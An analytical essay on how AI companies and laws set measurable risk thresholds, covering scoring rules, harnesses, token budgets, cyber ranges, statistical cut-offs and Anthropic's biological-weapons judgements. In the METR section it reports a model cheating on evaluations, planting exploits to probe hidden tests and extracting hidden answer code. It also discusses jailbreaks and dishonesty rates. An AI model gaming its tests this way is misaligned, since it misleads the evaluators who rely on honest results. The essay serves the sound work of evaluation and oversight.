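SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm. The definition, which xAI (2025) quotes in a framework dated 30 December, covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

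The law sets precise figures for severity but describes probability only in words. A model with a one in ten chance of contributing to 60 deaths is far more dangerous than a model with a one in a million chance, but both outcomes exceed the 50-death figure, so any distinction between them depends on the word "material". The single-incident rule also excludes harm that builds up from many small events. If criminals used a model to commit 10,000 separate frauds of $200,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold.

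Before release, a developer can only estimate whether a model will contribute to harm on this scale, and needs a risk model to translate measured capabilities into expected harm. After an attack, investigators can count the dead and injured, but they still have to judge whether the model "materially" contributed. Even with a complete record of the attack, investigators could disagree about that if the attacker also used textbooks, a search engine and two other chatbots.

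Companies choose very different amounts of harm. OpenAI calls harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, so its dollar figure is at least a hundred times California's. xAI (2025) used more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in its framework of 20 August, then adopted California's definition that December. The new definition lowered the number of casualties and added serious injuries, but xAI did not change its numerical limits on the model's behaviour. It had not derived those limits from the amount of harm in either version of its framework, so the new definition did not require new limits.

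### How rare numerical thresholds are

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). Two researchers split the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

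Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta shared the highest score, 50%, for risk indicator thresholds written in words. Numerical thresholds were rare, and eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or below on them. Stelling and colleagues singled out OpenAI for a numerical threshold on the pace of AI progress. Most of the other companies relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying an amount.

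Ten of the twelve also scored 10% or below on tracking external indicators, such as attackers' growing skill or the falling cost of getting a model to do dangerous work. Google DeepMind scored 50% and Meta scored 25%.

The scores partly measure how far each company is from SaferAI's own ideal. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from the proposal by Campos and colleagues, and Campos and Papadatos co-wrote both. They describe the standard as aspirational, so a score of 25% does not mean a company does a quarter of what is reasonable. SaferAI also helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check them.

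The study also scores published documents rather than practice, so a company with careful internal limits can score badly because its public framework is vague, and a company can score well on commitments it ignores. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a published report on a model and its tests) despite having committed to share its evaluation results. The criteria don't test whether a threshold is in the right place either, so a company could get credit for one set far too high to catch a dangerous model.

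The scores are also out of date for several companies. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, but Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Google and Meta published new versions of theirs in April 2026. Meta's policy now attaches test scores to some of its outcomes, so numerical thresholds may be a little more common than the study found.

### xAI's limits on its safeguards

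Stelling and colleagues also report that no company sets a measurable limit for its deployment safeguards, such as a refusal rate above 99% or a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). This conflicts with xAI's August 2025 framework. One of its release conditions is that a model answers fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries" about biology and chemistry, which xAI wrote with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. That amounts to a refusal rate above 95%, a less strict version of Stelling and colleagues' 99% example.

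They knew of this version, because they mention in a footnote that it removed the February draft's capability thresholds. The claim that no company specifies a measurable limit was therefore wrong, although a low score for xAI's limit would be defensible, since xAI developed the questions internally and did not tie the limit to any level of capability.

Meeting the limit is still weak evidence of safety. The limit applies to an average, so a model could refuse 96 questions out of 100, answer the four most dangerous and pass. xAI also does not specify whether the queries include jailbreak attempts. If they don't, the result is a poor guide to how the model responds to disguised requests.

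xAI's other limit concerns honesty. MASK is a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie, and xAI requires a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2. A model that lies 49% of the time is acceptable under this rule. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls both limits "near-meaningless" and argues that meeting them is little evidence of safety. It also quotes xAI's explanation that the MASK results of Grok Code Fast 1 raised no serious concerns because the model was for coding and not for general use. The framework contains no exception for coding models. A model comfortably within the limit would hardly have needed the explanation.

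Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the thresholds for cyber capabilities in xAI's draft framework. A month later, xAI left all six of the draft's ceilings out of the final framework. This broke no commitment, because the figures were examples and the draft applied only to models not yet in development. xAI kept several of the tests, including Cybench, and said it would add thresholds tied to other benchmarks. Its December 2025 framework repeats this plan but adds no new thresholds.

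xAI (2026) removed the remaining two limits in a framework that took effect on 30 June 2026. The new text refers to "risk tiers" and to thresholds but gives no figures for either, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Stelling and colleagues' claim, wrong about the August 2025 framework, is true of this one.

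## What makes a threshold measurable

xAI could check its refusal limit before releasing a model, but nobody could do the same with California's figure of 50 deaths, even though both are numbers. A threshold is numerical if it contains a figure. It is measurable if different evaluators, following the same instructions before release, would reach the same verdict. A threshold can have either property without the other.

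| | Evaluators can check it before release | Evaluators cannot check it before release |
|---|---|---|
| **With a percentage or amount** | The model completes a simulated attack in at least 30% of runs | The model raises expected deaths by 1,000 a year |
| **Without one** | The model completes the whole simulated attack at least once | The model significantly helps attackers |

A threshold is measurable if evaluators with the same test results would agree on whether a model has crossed it. It doesn't have to include a percentage. For example, an evaluator can check whether a model "completes the whole simulated attack at least once" by reading the log to see whether it took over the network. The threshold "raises expected deaths by 1,000 a year" gives a precise amount, but two evaluators who agreed on every test score could still estimate the deaths differently.

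Even "at least once" is not a complete instruction. To reach the same verdict, evaluators also need:

- a named test, including its version
- a fixed harness (the software, tools and settings through which the model takes the test) and a fixed budget of tokens
- a scoring rule that covers cheating as well as success and failure
- a number of runs, chosen in advance
- a decision rule that turns the results into a verdict and allows for chance
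- enough access for outsiders to repeat the test

Several of these are numbers, so the instructions for a measurable threshold usually include figures even when its wording doesn't. If a threshold meets every condition, evaluators will agree on the result, but the test may still measure the real danger poorly.

### The scoring rule

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results for its 50% time horizon from the same runs. The 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. By METR's definition, a model cheats if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would grade it.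 In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

| How METR treats the cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

If a company had set a threshold at 40 hours, a normal working week, Sol would be below it under METR's standard rule and above it under the other two. Discarding the runs also leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model, so the interval's upper end is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

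METR's standard rule, set before it tested Sol, is to count cheating as failure, so anyone applying that rule to these runs would get 11.3 hours. METR still does not consider any of the three figures robust. The rule can understate a model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. It can also overstate ability, because undetected cheating counts as success. For a cyber threshold, the rule could even count evidence of the relevant skill as failure, since breaking into the test environment takes some of that skill.

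METR also concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR had a written method for calculating a numerical time horizon, but the result was too uncertain to settle the question.

### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. Its results show how much a harness can change a score, although it does not test a dangerous skill. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between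 requests and condenses long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

Those two scores come from different reasoning settings, but that accounts for little of the gap. At the "max" setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. At "high", it scored 54.8% and 99.9%. With reasoning set to "none", it still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best Standard result.

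According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's headline score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made this mistake. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a large improvement over Sol, but that harness had held Sol back too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard got past the first level. Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI let it retain its reasoning and condense its conversations.

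A company with a threshold of 80% on this test would therefore have to specify the harness. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. A safety threshold concerns what someone could get out of the model, so the stronger harness is more suitable. But developers keep improving their harnesses, and a score from this year's version may not be comparable with last year's. A company could run both, as ARC Prize now does, and apply the threshold to the higher score.

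### The token budget

The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has become the best-known test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack alone. Its 32 steps run from first reconnaissance to a complete takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish them. The network is small and has no active defenders, and the test does not penalize a model for setting off alarms.

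AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first full completions in April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 runs.

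Each of those runs had a budget of 100 million tokens. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million. If a company had set its threshold at one full completion but allowed only 10 million tokens per run, every model that AISI tested, including Mythos Preview, would have stayed below that threshold.

A small token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the tokens a model needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the best models' time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The time horizon here is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's 50%.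 Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a small fixed budget understates the abilities of each generation by more than the last.

In an earlier study of cyber tasks, AISI found that every doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If *B*₀ is the starting budget, *s*₀ the success rate at that budget and *d* the gain from each doubling, the success rate at a larger budget *B* is roughly

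*s*(*B*) ≈ *s*₀ + *d* log₂(*B*/*B*₀).

If each doubling adds 5 points, going from 10 million tokens to 100 million adds about 17 points, and going from 100 million to a billion would add another 17. The pattern can't continue past 100%, and it does not hold for every kind of task. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting capability as a curve over the inference compute budget, with the test conditions stated, instead of as a single score. A curve gives more information, but someone still has to choose a point on it to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. AISI is trying to find the budget beyond which a model stops solving harder tasks. For The Last Ones, that point lies above 100 million tokens, because Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

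The budget could also follow what an attacker can afford. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, a harder AISI test, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. At that rate, 100 million tokens would cost about $230, which is very little for a criminal who expects to make thousands from an attack. A budget in dollars would buy more tokens as prices fell, so the test would keep up with attackers, but results from different years would no longer be comparable. A fixed token budget keeps results comparable but falls behind attackers as prices fall. AISI deliberately kept its limit of 2.5 million tokens to measure the long-term trend, while acknowledging that this limit understates what models can do.

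### Choosing the test

Precise instructions for running a test don't help if the test is a poor one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) gives three criteria for choosing benchmarks as key risk indicators. The benchmark must be unsaturated, meaning the best models still score well below the maximum. Researchers must accept it as a meaningful measure, and experts in the field must independently confirm that its tasks are relevant to the risk.

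Murray and colleagues exclude benchmarks that use another AI system to grade the answers, because old results can't be compared with new ones if the grader changes. This is one of the further requirements they add for convenience and might later relax.

They prefer benchmarks to other evidence mainly because benchmarks are cheap and can be run on any model. Uplift studies and red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model behave harmfully, are more comprehensive, but their results apply to one model and soon go out of date. There are too few reports of real incidents for much statistical analysis.

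Anterola and colleagues applied the three criteria to cyber tests in July 2026.

| Test | Unsaturated? | Validated? | Relevant to the risk? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | No, about 93% | Yes, by several companies | Partly, since it does not test a whole attack | Excluded |
| The Last Ones | Yes, 22 of 32 steps | By AISI over time, but no independent replication | Highly | Main indicator |
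| BountyBench | Yes, at most 5 of 47 tasks at the first attempt | Yes | Moderately, since it covers one phase of an attack | Secondary indicator |
| CyberGym, all 1,507 tasks (known flaws in real software) | Yes, about 20% | Partly, in one public study | Highly | Candidate |
| CyberGym, OpenAI's internal version | No, 81.8% for GPT-5.5 | No | Unknown | Excluded |
| VulnLMP | Unknown | No | Unknown | Excluded |

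A threshold has to specify the exact version of a test. For example, "50% on CyberGym" could refer to either of the two CyberGym entries in the table. Their scores aren't directly comparable, because the 20% comes from a 2025 study and GPT-5.5 is a newer model, so the full set may be closer to saturation than the table suggests.

Anterola and colleagues also changed the criterion for whether researchers accept a benchmark. Murray and colleagues judge this by citations and leaderboards, which mostly show that a benchmark is popular. Anterola and colleagues require independent replication, which is better evidence that it works. They chose The Last Ones as their main indicator even though it does not meet this stricter requirement. They may have had little choice, since no other test in the table covers a whole attack.

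Their evidence that The Last Ones is unsaturated is also weaker than it looks. Anterola and colleagues list a figure of 22 steps beside the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint's 6 completions in 10 runs, but that figure matches AISI's April average for the older checkpoint. If both figures described the same ten runs, the four unfinished runs would have averaged only 7 steps each. The newer checkpoint's true average was probably higher, which would put the test closer to saturation.

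A harder test may not stay useful for long either. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, which simulates a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI wrote in a blog post that "it was solved the first time we used it". Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The success rate can therefore distinguish Sol from the two Astra models, but it can't show whether one Astra model is more dangerous than the other.

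A saturated test can still support some thresholds. Campos and colleagues' fictional threshold of 60% on Cybench would still work as a trigger, because a model that scores 93% has clearly crossed it. The problem arises when a company needs a higher threshold for the next level of danger and scores are already too close to the maximum to set one.

### A proposed threshold for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues use The Last Ones to propose a minimum threshold, or "floor", that every company would share. Higher thresholds would cover finding flaws autonomously and breaking into hardened targets. A model reaches the floor if its rate of full completions is distinguishable from zero. The evaluators must give the model 100 million tokens per run, use a fixed harness and register the number of runs in advance. If a model reaches the floor, the company would have to strengthen its safeguards.

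A threshold of zero completed attacks meets most of the conditions for a measurable threshold. Anterola and colleagues chose zero as the cut-off because no model before 2026 had completed the attack, so the first completion marks a real change. They also argue that a cut-off such as 5% would be easier to dispute, because someone would have to defend that particular figure.

To allow for chance, they use a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard way to work out which success rates are compatible with a given number of successes. Suppose a model succeeds *k* times in *n* runs. The lower end of the 95% interval is the rate *p* at which a model would have only a 2.5% chance of doing at least that well:

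P(*k* or more successes in *n* runs, at rate *p*) = 0.025.

The upper end of the confidence interval is the success rate at which the model would have only a 2.5% chance of doing as badly as it did or worse. If the model never succeeds, the lower end is zero. A model reaches the proposed floor when the lower end is above zero.

That happens after a single success, however many runs the evaluators carry out. For *k* = 1, the equation becomes

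1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.025, so *p* = 1 − 0.975^(1/*n*).

This gives about 0.0025 for ten runs and 0.000025 for a thousand. Both are tiny but above zero. Even without the formula, one success is enough to rule out a success rate of exactly zero, because a model with that rate would never succeed.

The rule therefore requires only one success. Anterola and colleagues added the interval to stop the verdict "turning on a single noisy draw", but a single success can still decide it. A model with a 1% success rate has about a 10% chance of reaching the floor in ten runs, with or without the interval.

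"At least one success" may still be a good rule, because a model that really completed the attack once is capable of it, and an attacker may be able to try many times. But the number of runs then determines how strict the threshold is. A model with a 5% success rate has a 5% chance of at least one success in a single run, a 40% chance in ten runs and a 92% chance in fifty. Anterola and colleagues require evaluators to register the number of runs in advance but do not specify it, so a company could weaken the threshold by registering very few.

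A cut-off above zero would guard against one lucky run. The table compares the proposed floor with a version that requires the lower end of the interval to be above 5%.

| Completions in 10 runs | 95% interval for the true rate | Proposed floor (above 0) | Stricter cut-off (above 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0 to 0.31 | Not reached | Not reached |
| 1 | 0.003 to 0.45 | Reached | Not reached |
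| 2 | 0.03 to 0.56 | Reached | Not reached |
| 3 (Mythos Preview, April) | 0.07 to 0.65 | Reached | Reached |
| 6 (Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint) | 0.26 to 0.88 | Reached | Reached |

With the stricter cut-off, a model needs three completions in ten runs, and one with a true success rate of 1% would almost never reach that. But this cut-off also misses dangerous models more often. A model with a true success rate of 20% would fall short about two-thirds of the time. More runs reduce this problem. With fifty runs, the same cut-off requires seven completions, and the 20% model would reach it about 90% of the time.

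### How many failures show that a model is below a threshold

Both versions treat a model as safe until it succeeds often enough. A company that wants evidence that a model can't do something needs to look at the upper end of the interval. Ten failures in ten attempts are weak evidence, because the model's true success rate could still be as high as 31% (see table).

To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, evaluators need enough failures in a row that a model with a 5% rate would produce them at most 5% of the time:

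0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ 58.4.

That means 59 straight failures. With a single success, it would take 93 runs in total. The calculation puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side because it only tests whether the rate is too high. The intervals in the table leave 2.5% on each side, so using their upper end would take 72 straight failures.

Anterola and colleagues list a success rate below 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, after 15, 10 and 10 failures respectively. These are far too few failures to show that the rate is below 0.05. The evidence is even weaker for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.3 Codex, because AISI reports that only five runs by each went up to 100 million tokens, while the rest stopped at 10 million, where no model has ever finished. Five failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 52%.

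The extra runs would not cost a large company much. Help Net Security reports that successful runs by GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy cost a median of $429 each. At that price, 59 runs would cost about $25,000, although failed runs might cost more because the model may keep trying until it reaches its limit.

### Repeating the result

Sources disagree about how often GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones. Anterola and colleagues give 2 completions in 10 runs and cite OpenAI's system card. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports the same count from AISI's first results. But AISI gives 3 in 10 in its May post and doesn't explain the change. It may have done new runs or scored an old one differently.

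The difference between two and three completions in ten runs is almost no evidence about GPT-5.5's ability, because a model with a true success rate of 25% has a 28% chance of two completions and a 25% chance of three. Either count meets the proposed floor, so the disagreement matters only under the stricter cut-off, which GPT-5.5 reaches with three completions but not with two. If a company's duties depended on that cut-off, it would have a strong reason to argue for the lower count, and outsiders would need the records of each run to determine which count was right.

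They would also need to know exactly which version of the model AISI had tested. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a public disagreement over whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 at hacking. Both sides had accurate benchmark results, but some came from an early checkpoint that was close to GPT-5.5 and others came from a much stronger version with the same name.

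A test can differ from its description. In Zero Energy, a mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. According to Mathur, AISI intends to correct this and to test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside it. A company that writes "completes Zero Energy" into its threshold now will have to specify the version, because a model that succeeded with the misconfigured router might fail when it starts outside the network.

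Publishing a test lets anyone repeat it, but developers could then train their models on the answers. ARC Prize publishes its testing code and keeps the puzzles used for its main scores semi-private, so outsiders can check its method without seeing every question. If the test is a simulated attack, criminals could also practise on it.

Outside evaluators also depend on the developer for access. OpenAI gave METR a version of Sol without its usual safeguards, along with the model's raw reasoning. An evaluator with less access might detect less cheating, count more of it as success and report a longer time horizon. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change the conclusions, but warns against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

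## Linking a threshold to the tests actually run

Evaluators can name a test, fix its harness and budget, agree on every score and still measure the wrong thing. Every grader will give the same mark on a multiple-choice virology exam, but a student can pass it without having worked in a laboratory. The exam may therefore lack what social scientists call construct validity, which a test has if it measures what people take it to measure.

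Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, applied this idea to the first version of Anthropic's policy, which assigned each model a safety level based on evidence such as test scores and red-teaming results. Kasirzadeh asks whether different evaluators would assign the same level (reliability) and whether the level reflects the real risk (validity), which reliability does not guarantee.

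### From the wording to the decision

Several steps connect the words of a threshold with a decision about a model. For CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, they look roughly like this:

| Step | In the case of CB-2 |
|---|---|
| Wording | The model can "functionally substitute" for a world-leading specialist |
| Threat model | A well-funded team without such a specialist uses the model to develop a novel weapon |
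| Limiting step | Rare expertise and judgement |
| Test task | People work on a stand-in research problem with the model's help |
| Score | Graders mark the reports they produce |
| Decision | Anthropic judges whether the model has reached CB-2 and chooses safeguards |

Five connections link these six steps. If each had an independent 90% chance of being sound, the chance that all five were sound would be 59% (0.9⁵).

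A threat model covers only the scenarios its writers thought of. The Frontier Model Forum says analysts can find scenarios by starting from a catastrophe and asking how a model might contribute, or by starting from a model's abilities and asking how someone might misuse them. Both methods can miss scenarios. The first version of Anthropic's policy covered devastation "directly caused by an AI model", and Kasirzadeh points out that this wording excludes indirect causes. It also excludes attackers who combine several models that each look safe when tested alone. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but any company that tests one model at a time can still miss such combinations.

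The limiting step is the one that stops most people who attempt an attack. A model that helps only with other steps adds little danger, so the test should target this one. However, experts can be wrong about which step it is. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put novices in a laboratory for eight weeks to test whether AI helped them. The researchers had expected the novices to struggle with growing cells, because people usually learn this skill from a mentor. More than half of those without AI managed it, but far fewer than expected completed the later tasks.

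Even when a test targets the right step, its tasks may call for a different skill. Experts write most biology benchmarks and use technical language. Hong and colleagues suggest that a novice may not know what to ask a model or notice when its answer is wrong, so a high score may show only that the model would help an expert.

The score then depends on how much effort the evaluators put into elicitation. Anthropic allowed Mythos 5.1 a million tokens for one of its CB-2 tests, on designing RNA sequences. That many tokens cost about $50 at the price of Fable 5.1, the same model with stronger safeguards, while the team in the threat model has millions of dollars.

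Test items can also be faulty. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, found that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If the broken tasks reject correct solutions, a flawless model would score about 70% and could never cross a threshold of 80%. If they accept wrong solutions, a model that can't solve any of the tasks would score about 30%. Repeating the test doesn't correct either error, because the same tasks give the same wrong results every time. Such faults are probably harder to find in biology than in software, where a programmer can run the code.

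Finally, turning a score into a decision requires a rule for how high a score is too high. For CB-2, Anthropic relies mostly on expert judgement instead.

### How Anthropic applies CB-2

Anthropic released its latest model on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two names refer to the same underlying model, and that Fable has stronger safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic decided that the model does not reach CB-2. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main results from the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

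The participants used Mythos 5.2 on one of two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare earths. In the first scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the second. Graders estimated that reproducing the submitted reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. If a working day is eight hours and the participants used all 16 hours, the model made the work about 7.5 times faster. But no report produced with this model or any earlier one has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

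Anthropic gave more weight to the low feasibility scores and the experts' comments than to the time saved. The card describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing barely relevant papers or overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. This fits the wording of CB-2, because judgement is a large part of what a world-leading specialist would contribute, and a model that helps a team write a plan in two days instead of fifteen does not replace that specialist if the plan is unworkable.

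The participants' own opinions are weaker evidence. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, participants without access to AI became more confident over the weeks that it would have helped them, while those with access became less confident that it was helping. Anthropic's participants were also guessing, because they had not tried doing the same work without the model.

Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but asks what higher score would have changed the verdict. Anthropic publishes such a figure for automated AI research. In its Transparency Hub summaries, Anthropic (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on a test built from real engineering problems, and that a model able to replace the company's research staff should reach 85%. The summaries give no cut-off for CB-2. Anthropic could set one, such as a feasibility score of 7 out of 10. Graders would still have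 to decide what deserves a 7, but outsiders could see how close each new model came to the cut-off.

Expert judgement also decided the verdicts for earlier models. Mythos 5.1 made modest gains on Anthropic's automated tests, but experts who red-teamed it found that its original ideas were weak and its strategic judgement and technical calibration were poor. Anthropic wrote in the model's card that it held its judgement on CB-2 "with some uncertainty". Opus 5.5 did not improve on Mythos 5.1's weaknesses. It sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on papers' abstracts, and it made errors that users without relevant expertise did not notice.

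Kasirzadeh argues that red-teamers may be less skilled or inventive than a real attacker and can try only a small part of what people might ask a model. For CB-2, this would make the model look safer than it is, because a specialist who gets little out of the model in a few days may not have found the best way to use it. Kasirzadeh recommends combining red-teaming with other methods, including monitoring after release.

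Some models receive much less testing. Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and fast model, on biology with automated tests only. It concluded that Haiku had not reached CB-2 because Haiku was well below Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 in biology, and none of them had reached it. This argument assumes that a model that is weaker overall is also weaker at everything that matters for a weapon. That is not quite true of Haiku, which beat Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences. According to Anthropic, Haiku struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences, so the conclusion is probably right. But a small model with one unusual strength could pose a risk that evaluators would miss if they reasoned this way.

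### Significant help below the threshold

In June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2. In the same passage of the system card, it wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and called its decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

The words "functionally substitute" make the two statements compatible. Suppose a team with a specialist would need four years to develop a weapon. A model that cuts this to two years gives the team significant uplift. But if a team without a specialist still fails with the model's help, the model has not reached CB-2.

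Anthropic had adopted this wording only a month earlier. The old wording covered help for expert-backed teams, so a model that significantly helps well-resourced actors might well have reached the threshold, though that would also have depended on the kind of weapon. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the change as an "updated threshold".

Whether the new wording is reasonable depends on who is likely to attempt such a weapon. Anthropic calls rare expert talent "the limiting factor in developing novel weapons". If that is right, a team without a specialist will fail however much the model speeds up the rest of its work. But a state weapons programme may already employ specialists and be limited instead by time or the number of failed experiments. A model could make such a programme much more dangerous without replacing anyone, and that danger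 would not count towards CB-2. Anthropic did restrict Mythos 5's help with biological research that could be used for good or harm, so the model's safeguards did not depend on the CB-2 verdict alone.

### Thresholds without tests and tests without threats

To check a company's verdict, an outsider needs to know which tests the company uses for each threshold. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute found "no clear mapping" between the risk indicators in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and specific tests or numerical thresholds. The policy gave a figure for one level of AI research but described the indicators for weapons in words. Anthropic acknowledged being "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". It kept a list of capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, and shared it only with selected organisations, such as the UK's AI institute and the Frontier Model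 Forum.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic preferred the flexibility of "affirmative cases" to evaluations approved by its board. An affirmative case is a written argument, with evidence, for a conclusion such as "this model has not reached the threshold". This approach suits a field where tests go out of date within months, because the company can replace an outdated test without rewriting its policy. But the company can also choose its evidence after seeing the results, so readers can't easily tell whether different evidence would have led to a different verdict. The system cards for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 share this strength and weakness.

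The Future of Life Institute reached the same conclusion about OpenAI, whose indicators were also mostly in words and not clearly mapped to tests. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 is still in use, so this finding is less dated than the one about Anthropic. Google DeepMind also described its levels for weapons and cyber risks in words. It paired each misuse level with a recommended security level from a scale by the research organisation RAND, and gave reasons for the pairing. The pairing specifies what Google should do once a model reaches a level, but not which test result would show that it has.

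xAI had the opposite problem. It set numerical limits on named tests, but the Future of Life Institute found that these were not tied to any threat scenario. Anyone could see whether a model had met the limit on dishonesty, for example, but not which attack or accident the limit was supposed to prevent. Meta described its threat scenarios but withheld the details of how someone could carry them out, for security reasons. That is sensible for a weapon, although it means that outsiders have to trust Meta's choice of test tasks.

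### What a proxy test can show

To test whether a model can help with biological weapons, companies use safer or easier proxy tasks that require some of the same skills. Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) lists many, including knowledge questions, long virology tasks and short tasks in computational biology. It also reports trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a weapon. From these results, Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the level of help its policy was concerned with. Results on an easy proxy can't support the stronger claim that the model was dangerous.

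An easy proxy tests a skill that a model would need to help an attacker but that many harmless models also have. If a model can't answer basic questions about viruses, it is unlikely to guide someone through making one. Stelling and colleagues call this reasoning an inability argument. A model that answers correctly may still fail at everything else the attack requires.

A calculation shows how lopsided the evidence is. Suppose that, before the test, evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass the proxy 98% of the time and a harmless one 50% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous becomes

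(0.1 × 0.02) / (0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.4%.

If it passes, the chance becomes

(0.1 × 0.98) / (0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 18%.

A failure nearly settles the question, while a pass leaves the model more likely harmless than not.

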